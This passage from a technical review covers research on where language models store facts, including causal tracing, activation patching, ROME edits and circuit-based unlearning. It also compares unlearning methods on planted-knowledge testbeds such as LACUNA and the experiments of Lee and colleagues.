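For the first step, they converted the subject's hidden state into its 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In later layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the other steps, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%.

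When the subject comes first in the sentence, its hidden state can't depend on the question that follows. The model therefore looks up facts about the Space Needle before it processes the part of the prompt that asks for its city or height. An edit to the third step can block one way of asking while leaving the looked-up fact in place. An edit to the first step removes the fact for every later question, but may also damage other facts about the same subject.

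The three steps don't cover every case. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, and the attention heads that perform it often store links between subjects and answers in their weights. The roles of different layers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token.

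### Tracing one fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001.

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looks for the places where a repair brings the answer back. It runs the model once on the clean prompt and saves every hidden state. It then runs the model on the noisy prompt, but replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved one. The effect of that hidden state is

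P(Seattle, noisy prompt with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noisy prompt).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs there brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention outputs brought back up to 1.6.

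Causal tracing locates an activation, not the weights that supplied the information in it. The hidden state at layer 15 contains everything that the first 15 layers added, so a large effect there shows only that the information has arrived by then. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored an early hidden state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their noisy values. The early states lost their effect, so they must act through the MLP layers that come after them. Holding the attention outputs in the same way made no comparable difference.

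Activation patching is the general operation of replacing an activation in one run with its value from another. The second run need not use noise. One could copy the subject's hidden state from "The Colosseum is in the city of" and see whether the answer changes from Seattle to Rome. Path patching replaces only what one component sends to another, so it tests a connection. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates the effect of a swap as

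(clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of the output.

This scores all activations at once, but like Top-K's formula it has no term for pairs.

Neuron attribution asks how much a single MLP neuron contributes to "Seattle". It scores neurons as SIMU does, but with the probability of the answer in place of the forget loss:

score = c × ∫₀¹ P′(αc) dα,

where c is the neuron's normal activation, α scales it up from zero, and P′ is the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the activation. If nothing else is scaled, the integral is exactly P(c) − P(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. With 0.92 for the neuron on and 0.80 for it off, the score is 0.12. A single gradient taken at 0.92 could miss most of this, because a probability near 1 responds little to small changes.

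Each neuron has its own key and value, so this method comes closer to identifying specific weights than causal tracing does. But the score measures an activation, and a neuron may score high only because it passes on information from earlier layers. Agarwal and colleagues credit Wu and colleagues (2023) with using summed gradients to find neurons for unlearning. They add that most such work tested models like BERT, which fill in missing words, and that it is largely unclear how well this work transfers to models that predict the next word.

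Circuit discovery looks for a pathway through the model, which it treats as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges carry one component's output to another's input. A search algorithm removes edges, often by replacing what they carry with values from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much the output distribution changes. The remaining edges form the circuit, a small set that reproduces the original output on the chosen prompts. For the Space Needle, the circuit might run from early MLP layers at the subject's last token, through a few attention heads, to the final token. Unlike a ranked list of neurons, a circuit includes the relations between components.

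### Compensation by later layers

All these methods can go wrong if components stand in for one another. Suppose two components both help to produce "Seattle". Whether a test detects them depends on how they combine:

| | Remove one from the clean run | Restore one in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both necessary (AND) | Answer disappears | Answer stays missing |
| Either sufficient (OR) | Answer stays | Answer returns |

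A researcher who only removes components will overlook the OR pair, and one who only restores them will overlook the AND pair.

A later layer reads the running sum, so it can also add more when an earlier contribution is removed. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. For example, suppose an early MLP layer adds 6 units of evidence for "Seattle", and a later layer adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 10. If the early layer's contribution is removed, the later layer adds 6 more units and the total stays at 10.

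| Intervention | Early layer adds | Later layer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Remove early layer | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove later layer | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove early layer, hold later layer at 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The early layer normally supplies most of the evidence, but it seems to contribute nothing when tested alone. Removing only the early layer reduces the evidence by 0 units and removing only the later layer reduces it by 4, but removing both reduces it by 10. The additional 6 units come from an interaction between the layers, which testing one component at a time cannot detect. Holding the later layer at its normal output reveals the early layer's direct contribution. Neuron attribution also misses the interaction, because its score equals the effect of a single removal.

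Some compensation requires no backup knowledge. Transformers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before a layer uses it. If two contributions at right angles have sizes 3 and 4, rescaling their sum to length 1 changes their sizes to 0.6 and 0.8. If the larger one is removed before rescaling, the smaller one's size becomes 1, even though the component that produced it has the same output as before.

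The cause of the compensation affects which weights unlearning needs to change. If a later layer has its own copy of the fact, removing the early copy leaves the fact in the weights. If the later layer only amplifies a faint trace from elsewhere, unlearning should target the source of that trace. A single removal gives the same result in both cases. Geva and colleagues blocked or zeroed several neighbouring layers at once, which limits how much nearby layers can compensate but locates the fact less precisely.

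### Does the traced layer predict the best layer to edit?

None of the tracing methods changes a weight, so Meng and colleagues added a test that does. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the outgoing weights W of one MLP layer so that the Space Needle's activations k, which serve as its key, produce a new output v that makes the model answer "Paris". The new weights are

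W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where C contains the products of the layer's activations, summed over ordinary text. C plays the same role as the matrix A in K-FAC, so ROME takes account of interactions between weights within the layer. Suppose k = (1, 1), and the first neuron is active so often that its entry in C is 100, while the second neuron's is 1 and the off-diagonal entries are zero. The second neuron's weights then supply 99% of the change, which spares the many other subjects that use the first.

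Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit from causal traces averaged over many facts, and ROME worked well at that layer. Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where to edit that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives. For each fact, they used ROME to insert the false answer at different layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at that layer. They scored success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible.

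At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where the trace was stronger. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once one knows the layer, the trace adds 0.1 percentage points.

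This result may be weak evidence because nearly every edit succeeded, which left little for the trace to predict. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so the 94.7% may mostly reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. In these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more to explain, but the trace still added at most 3.2 points. That maximum came from an artificial task that, like causal tracing, gave the model a noisy subject.

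Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what earlier or later layers add to the running sum. On this account, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. This fits Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation leaves a puzzle. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so one would expect it to matter where information enters.

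They also argue that tracing and editing have different purposes. Tracing shows which hidden states contain the information during a run, while editing requires finding where a change to the weights will alter the answer. Changes at any of several points in the computation can do this, and the best place to edit need not be near where the information is stored.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the opposite inference, that a successful edit at a location shows the behaviour is stored there. They studied truthfulness, a broader behaviour than recalling one fact, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. An established method had picked out 16 heads as where the model represents truthfulness. With that method's own edits, these heads did far better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and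 the difference disappeared. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning the model's attention outputs in every layer. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is stored there, unless edits elsewhere fail.

### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

Unlearning is supposed to remove a fact from a model, but an edit can change the model's answer just by overriding the fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) asked whether the choice of components to edit affects what knowledge remains afterward. They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on facts from CounterFact and on the sports played by 1,567 athletes.

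Guo and colleagues compared two approaches to choosing components. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, ranks components by their effect on the final answer. The other approach looks for the MLP layers that add facts about the subject, which is the first step of recall. For the athletes, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct sport from the hidden state after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so the researchers chose the MLP layers in those ranges. For CounterFact, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer to the output, then the MLP layers that feed those components.

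They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to forget the facts, using the same number of trainable parameters for output tracing, fact lookup and random selection. The following results are for forgetting that basketball players play basketball. The multiple-choice column shows how often the model still chose the right sport when asked in a format not used during unlearning. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

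| Components trained | Forgotten facts, original format | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Fact lookup contrasts most clearly with attribution patching. The model forgot equally thoroughly with both methods in the original format, but with attribution patching it still gave the right sport in three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Fact lookup's advantage over training the whole model is much smaller, at 8.6 points. Guessing among four sports would score about 25%, so a score of 11% suggests that the model avoids basketball. It doesn't show that fact lookup erased more than training the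 whole model did.

In another task, the models learned a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the facts they hadn't been retaught, compared with about 20% for fact lookup. If these are plain accuracies, a model that guessed among three sports would score about 33%, so only the 63% indicates surviving knowledge. Training the whole model or random components was competitive with fact lookup on this test. Results for the CounterFact edits didn't distinguish the methods, because no model recovered more than 7%.

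Probes gave more direct evidence. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could still detect the original sport from early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. After fact-lookup edits, the probe detected the original sport least often, and it detected the new sport from earlier layers onward. This pattern is expected if edits guided by output tracing change the last step and leave the lookup intact.

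That explanation fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. In the experiment with 16 CounterFact facts, the components chosen by attribution patching included 60% of the parameters in the MLP layers that extract facts, but only 9.1% of those in the layers that look them up. For causal tracing, the figures were 30% and 36.4%. Causal tracing may still have missed the layers that mattered most, but a general preference for extraction layers can't explain its results on that task.

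### Where Hase and Guo conflict

Guo and colleagues present their work as a qualification of Hase and colleagues' conclusion, but the results agree on a good deal. Both groups find causal tracing a poor guide to editing. In the format used for training, Guo and colleagues' different choices of components performed about equally well across the editing tasks, as one would expect if many layers can override a fact. The differences appeared in new formats, in retraining and in probes. Hase and colleagues also measured paraphrases and found no useful link to the traces, but their success scores all came from outputs, so they couldn't tell whether an edit had overridden a fact or removed it.

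The two papers also give similar practical advice. Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle MLP layer. Guo and colleagues edited early MLP layers and, for each model and dataset, used the same layers for every fact. They didn't show that locating an individual fact improves the edit, a claim that Hase and colleagues tested and rejected.

The real disagreement is over whether understanding the mechanism helps to change a model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues suspect that it may not always help, while Guo and colleagues argue that it does if one identifies the right step. Guo and colleagues' baselines included random MLP layers and all MLP layers, but not a block of early MLP layers chosen by depth alone. Comparing such a block with the fact-lookup layers would show whether probes and patching improve on a rule of thumb.

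Later work is discouraging about localization in general, although it didn't test fact lookup. Lee and colleagues compared three published methods for choosing where to unlearn, using the TOFU questions and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each method chose 10% of the value vectors in the MLP layers. The researchers scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning (higher is better). Randomly chosen value vectors scored higher than all three methods on both models. They scored 0.529 on the Llama model, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 on the OLMo model, compared with 0.508 to 0.542. However, two of the methods were designed to select individual weights or add-on modules, and Lee and colleagues adapted them to select value vectors.

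These methods might have failed because they targeted the wrong places, or because targeting the right places offers no advantage. Comparing localization methods can't show which explanation is correct, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) and a second experiment by Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by setting where the facts will be stored before the model learns them.

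### Circuits that separate what to change from what to keep

A lookup layer handles many facts, so correctly locating one fact does not show what else depends on that location. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by finding one circuit for the forget set and another for a retained task. It also removes and restores each component's inputs to classify how they combine, using both tests to distinguish AND from OR as shown earlier.

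Suppose components A and B produce the answer to be forgotten, and the retained task needs both B and C. If either A or B can produce the answer alone, both have to change, but the retained task needs B to stay the same, so B is in conflict. If the answer needs A and B together, changing A is enough and B can stay the same. The right edit differs between the two cases even though the components are the same. CLUE therefore passes a test that the essential graph failed, because removing the relations between components can change what the method edits.

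To apply this to a whole model, CLUE gives each component a value of 1 if it should stay and 0 if it should change. It writes both circuits as a logical formula that requires the forget circuit to output 0 and the retain circuit to output 1. A standard solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula with as few conflicts as possible. CLUE trains components with the value 0 only on the forget set, trains those in conflict on both sets, and freezes the rest.

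CLUE loses much of this detail by simplifying how it treats sums. Inputs to a running sum often just add up, so no single one is necessary or sufficient. CLUE treats such sums as OR in the forget circuit and as AND in the retain circuit. Every component in a forget sum then has to change and every component in a retain sum has to stay, so any component in both is in conflict. If all the relations were sums, comparing two lists of components would give the same answer, so the logic adds something only where the model has genuine AND or OR relations.

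Chen and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, they tried to remove the model's knowledge useful for cyberattacks while keeping its ability to judge whether a text is positive or negative. WAGLE is a method that scores individual weights.

| | Parameters changed | Cyberattack questions | Retained task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | n/a | 55.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
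| Same training loss, all weights | 100% | 32.8% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| WAGLE | 90.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58.2% | 26.7% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge than the other methods and scored much higher on the retained task, where training raised its score well above the original model's. On tasks outside the retain set, it scored only 0.4 points higher than WAGLE and 23.6 points lower than the original model. With other choices of retained task, the best score on those outside tasks was 45.8%. The formula protects only abilities that have a supplied circuit. The edit also changed 58% of the parameters, which is too many to locate knowledge about cyberattacks precisely.

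When Chen and colleagues let the second stage of training change every weight instead of only the components in conflict, accuracy on the retained task fell by 26.4 points. This supports restricting the edit, but it doesn't establish whether the classification itself helps, because the comparison changes both which weights can move and how many. Training only a random selection of the same size would separate the two effects.

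Adding retained tasks tests the explanation better. If shared components make forgetting harder, protecting more abilities should create more conflicts and weaken the forgetting. Chen and colleagues tried between one and ten retained tasks and found that as the number grew, forgetting weakened and accuracy on other tasks rose. This agrees with the prediction, although extra retained data could produce the same trade-off without shared components. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* makes a related objection to CLUE and similar work, which vary the unlearning algorithm but not the amount of sharing inside the model.

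The circuits also change during unlearning. In the cyberattack experiment, the share of components in conflict fell from 44.2% to 28.0%, and the share needed only for the forget set rose from 3.7% to 8.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that training separated the two circuits. But the unlearned model needs a circuit to produce its new responses to the forget set, so the later figures may describe that circuit rather than the old knowledge. CLUE computes its circuits once, before any weights change, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. Those circuits can guide the first steps of an edit, but they can't show which components the model will rely on afterwards.

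## Tests on models where the storage location is known

Comparing a new localization method with an established one is a weak check, because the two can agree and both be wrong. For example, two methods that rank neurons by activation size would both pick a neuron that is highly active on every text, regardless of which fact they are used to locate. Matteo Boglioni and colleagues, who built the *LACUNA* testbed, call this kind of check circular, since nobody has independent evidence that the established method is right.

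*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) describes a benchmark that partly avoids this problem. A localization method picked the vectors that encode each concept, and deleting those vectors removed the knowledge. The deletion is independent evidence that the vectors matter, but it doesn't rule out that other weights also hold the concept.

The other way out is to decide where a model will store something before the model learns it.

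### Choosing the location in advance

Ordinary training updates every weight on every example. Masked training multiplies each weight's gradient by a number that depends on the example:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · mᵢ(z) · ∂L(z)/∂wᵢ.

Here η is the step size, L(z) is the loss on example z, and mᵢ(z) is 1 if example z can update weight i and 0 if it cannot. The output still depends on all the weights, including those the example cannot update.

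Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a general version of this idea in *Gradient Routing*, where masks can block gradients anywhere in the network. In their experiments, they placed masks on the outputs of a few layers. A mask there stops a gradient from passing through one output, but the example may still change weights in earlier layers through other outputs. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the formula above. They report that this confines the information better and does less damage to retained knowledge.

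In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a network that compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They trained the first 16 numbers only on the digits 0 to 4 and the last 16 only on the digits 5 to 9, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate network to redraw digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. This separation is not automatic, because a network trained on only one group of digits can redraw the other group quite well.

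Masked training can also draw in knowledge that nobody assigned to the location. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single position in the hidden state. That position also became associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", which they had not routed there. They call this absorption. It helps remove a capability when some of the relevant training data has no label. Shilov and colleagues, for instance, confined biology to chosen weights while training a model on Wikipedia. At the same level of performance on other topics, their model was worse at biology than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out.

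Absorption complicates tests of localization because related text can add knowledge to the chosen weights that isn't in any planted example. Researchers can limit this by planting facts that appear nowhere else, such as details about invented people.

### Finding planted neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built an early test of this kind in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (This Chang is not the one whose team disabled neuronal paths in image classifiers.) They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as a variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, chose a random 0.1% or 1% of its value vectors, and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so they could then run a localization method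 and count how many of the chosen neurons it found.

The researchers also ran a second test on text that the models had memorized during ordinary training, where nobody knows the true location. They switched off the neurons that each method identified and measured how much of the text the model could still produce. The table shows results for Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the first test, they had planted each sentence in 0.1% of the value vectors. In the second, they switched off 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

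| Method | Planted neurons found, naming 0.1% | Planted neurons found, naming 0.5% | Accuracy lost on target text | Accuracy lost on other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 86.7% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 73.9% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Size of activation | 21.6% | 52.5% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Summed gradients | 18.0% | 30.2% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
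| Switching off one neuron at a time | 16.5% | 26.6% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

Slimming and Hard Concrete evaluate all the neurons together, while the other three methods score each neuron separately. Slimming multiplies each activation by an adjustable number and trains those numbers to keep the text memorized, with a penalty that pushes as many as possible towards zero. Hard Concrete is similar but pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1, so that each neuron is nearly off or nearly on.

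Chang and colleagues believe that the joint methods did better because they account for the effect of switching off many neurons at once. This is more convincing because the last method in the table before random choice measures exactly the effect of removing each neuron, so better estimates of individual effects could not close the gap with the joint methods. The result supports part of Zuo and colleagues' suggestion, since accounting for how neurons combine helped to find the right ones. But the joint methods return only a list of neurons and don't show which neurons depend on which. The penalty also discourages them from selecting duplicates, which is the same drawback for unlearning that L-FOCI has.

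Even with the best method, the second test did more damage to related texts. On GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address made the model worse at reproducing others, and switching off those for a line of poetry, Shakespeare or the Bible affected the other lines. Either the method failed to find the neurons specific to each text, or the model uses the same neurons for several texts. Chang and colleagues leave the question open, and the planted sentences can't be used to answer it because each model received only one.

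The planted location is a little uncertain, because training may have changed some of the chosen vectors without making them necessary for the sentence. If so, a method that leaves those vectors out is not wrong. All the methods found a larger share of the neurons when there were fewer to find, which would make sense if the model then needed a larger share of the vectors it was given.

### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong place

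Finding the right neurons would be of little use for unlearning if changing other neurons worked just as well. Lee and colleagues tested whether it does, after finding that published localization methods did no better than a random choice of value vectors. They had adapted two of those methods, which might have explained the failure. But one of the two, WAGLE, scored 0.532 on the trade-off between forgetting and retention when they ran it on individual weights as its designers intended, compared with 0.536 for random weights.

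For the controlled test, the researchers first trained a model on TOFU's retain set, updating all the weights. This served as the retrained model. They then chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set. Finally, they made the model unlearn the forget set in two ways, once by changing only the vectors trained on it and once by changing only a different 10% of the value vectors.

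Lee and colleagues measured memorization by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can finish correctly. If it needs three tokens out of ten, the extraction strength is 0.7. A good unlearning method lowers this number on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each mixture, and took the area under the curve, where a larger area is better.

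| Unlearning objective | Llama, right vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, right vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

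Each figure is an average over five random seeds. The right vectors scored better in half of the comparisons, and the largest difference was 0.007. No difference was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues got a similar result with invented phone numbers and email addresses; the right vectors scored 0.482 and the others 0.473.

The unlearning objectives may have been too indirect, because they depended only on the model's final outputs. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each MLP layer to match the outputs of the same layer in the retrained model. Changing the other vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the ones that stored the information.

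This could happen because an MLP layer adds up the contributions of its neurons. Suppose training on the forget set changed one neuron's value vector so that it adds 3 to the score of the right answer. Another neuron has an activation of 2 on the same question. If we change that second neuron's value vector so that it adds −1.5 per unit of activation, it contributes −3, which cancels the 3 added by training. The layer's output is then the same as if the model had never learned the answer.

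When Lee and colleagues edited only the other vectors, the planted vector didn't change. Everything that the forget set had written into the model was still there, and anyone who reversed the edit would get the answers back, so the experiment's design guaranteed that the edit only suppressed them. The experiment shows that changes in many different places can stop a model from giving an answer, but not that those changes remove the same information. Lee and colleagues did not test recovery.

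### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether unlearning methods reach the weights that hold the information. They planted personal details from 1,200 synthetic profiles in two versions of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each profile had items such as an email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number.

They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own separate, random 5% of the maskable weights, which are all the weights except the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer blocks. Text about a profile could change only its group's weights. They also trained the model on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, which could change any weight. Mixing this text in throughout training helped the model keep its general abilities. In Chang and colleagues' test, by contrast, the model trained only on the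 planted sentence.

When each group's mask covered only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized the profiles well enough to use. Even at 5%, the models memorized less than when all the weights were trainable. After training, the researchers kept only the details that a model could give when asked. The forget set came from three of the groups and the retain set from the other three, so the information to be forgotten was stored in 15% of the maskable weights and the information to be kept was stored in a different 15%.

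To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how strongly the unlearning method changed it. They calculated the probability that a random weight from the forget mask has a higher score than a random weight from outside it, which is known as the area under the ROC curve. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance. Suppose two weights inside the mask moved by 5 and 3, and two outside it moved by 4 and 1. The weight inside moved more in three of the four pairs, so the precision is 0.75.

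Besides the size of the change, the researchers measured how far unlearning reversed the change from training. If planting the profiles moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.14 and unlearning moved it back to 0.11, unlearning undid 75% of the change. A third score compares each change with what the same method does to a model that has nothing planted in those weights. The researchers reported each method's best result across all the scores, a choice that favors the methods.

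They tested three existing methods:

- AlphaEdit builds on ROME and changes MLP layers in the early-to-middle part of the model, while trying to leave retained facts alone.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose the parts of the model where the forget set and the retain set pull in different directions, and trains only those parts.
- SimNPO trains the whole model to make the forgotten answers less likely, and pushes less hard as they become unlikely.

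They compared these with an "oracle" that knows the forget mask. It changes only the weights in the mask, with a simple objective that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. These are the results for forgetting email addresses:

| Model | Method | Forgotten answers, tokens still correct | Retained answers, tokens correct | Change in MMLU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
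| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

None of the existing methods targeted the planted weights to any useful degree. The oracle can change only those weights, so its high precision is more a check on the metric than a finding.

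In the table, MemFlex's results on the 7B model match the oracle's except in precision. The table leaves out the probability that the model gave the retained answers, which fell to about 0% after MemFlex, compared with 99.9% for the oracle, even though the model still ranked the correct tokens first. SimNPO kept that probability at 100% but badly damaged the 7B model's general knowledge. SimNPO was also better than the oracle at making the models forget phone numbers. It left 1.7% of tokens correct in the 1B model and 1.1% in the 7B model, while the oracle left 6.3% and 11.0%.

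Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details by training each model on other people's details and questioning it 200 times about each forgotten profile. They recovered a large share of the email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after the oracle. They take this as evidence that changing the right weights erases information instead of hiding it.

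The other results fit this conclusion less well. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone numbers and driver's licences, with a precision close to 0.5. MemFlex also leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. The attack was mild because it reused the earlier instruction tuning, which trains only the last two layers. It could bring out information that still reached those layers but could not repair damage in the layers below them.

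### Do the two results conflict?

Lee and colleagues found that it made no difference whether unlearning changed the weights that store the target knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues found that when an edit was confined to those weights, the model forgot the knowledge well and resisted its recovery. Three differences between the experiments might explain why their results differ.

Granularity is the least likely explanation. Lee and colleagues planted information in whole value vectors, while Boglioni and colleagues scattered it over individual weights. When Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, the models memorized the profiles about equally well. They didn't run the unlearning methods on those models, so granularity could still matter there.

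The way the researchers planted the information probably matters more. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model had already learned the retain set with all its weights. The vectors later trained on the forget set therefore also held retained knowledge, and changing them was about as risky as changing any others. In LACUNA, the retained profiles had separate weights, which the oracle never changed. LACUNA's design controls where information is stored, but it also removes much of the sharing between profiles, which makes a precise edit unusually safe. The forget and retain sets also always covered different kinds of detail, such as email addresses and phone numbers, because some methods performed badly when both sets contained the same kind.

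The experiments seem to conflict mostly because they measure success differently. Judged by outputs alone, they largely agree, because SimNPO and MemFlex could make a model stop giving the planted details while changing weights almost indiscriminately. The case for the oracle rests mainly on recovery, which Lee and colleagues didn't measure. Their result shows whether a model gives the answer, but it shows little about whether the information is gone.

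This explanation needs one more experiment. The oracle differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it changes. Boglioni and colleagues report no run of the same objective on a wrong mask, so the objective could be the reason for the oracle's good results. Lee and colleagues compared the right weights with the wrong ones under the same objective, but did not test recovery. The missing experiment would run the oracle's objective on the forget mask and on a random mask of the same size, then attack both models in the same way. If the model trained with the forget mask resists recovery better, knowing the location helps to erase information. If both resist equally well, the oracle's good results come from its objective.

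Results from a model with no planted location suggest that the choice of layers can at least affect outputs. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) tested the removal of people's identities from a model that processes images and text. Training only the MLP layers with the strongest causal traces gave substantial forgetting and good retention. Training random layers of equal size caused forgetting just as readily, but the knowledge the model was supposed to keep collapsed as well. Attention layers also had a strong trace, yet training them caused little forgetting, so a strong trace was not enough to identify a good place to edit.

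*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) proposes using evidence about storage as one input when choosing which weights to update, and letting that choice change during unlearning. This fits the results above, because the best weights to change depend on whether the aim is to change the answer or to remove information, and on what else those weights do.

### What a planted location leaves out

LACUNA's forget mask is random, which is an unusual way for a model to store information. The mask contains about 15% of the maskable weights in every large matrix, so a method that selects whole layers or neurons gains nothing from its selection. It can score above 0.5 only by moving the right individual weights within them. Boglioni and colleagues looked separately at the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could edit and found no better precision there. That result is fair for these models, but AlphaEdit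 might be more precise on an ordinary model if ordinary training gathers facts into early MLP layers, as the recall experiments suggest.

Gradients may also be a poor guide to planted weights because of the planting method. Training on the profiles adjusts only the weights in the mask, until changing them further would barely reduce the loss, which pushes their gradients towards zero. It leaves the weights outside the mask unchanged, so their gradients could easily be as large or larger. Ordinary training adjusts every weight on every example, so this difference disappears.

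Boglioni and colleagues accept that a normal model may not store a memory in any one place. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that developers know where to delete it later. This could make unlearning easier in future models, but it would not explain what unlearning does to models already trained in the usual way.

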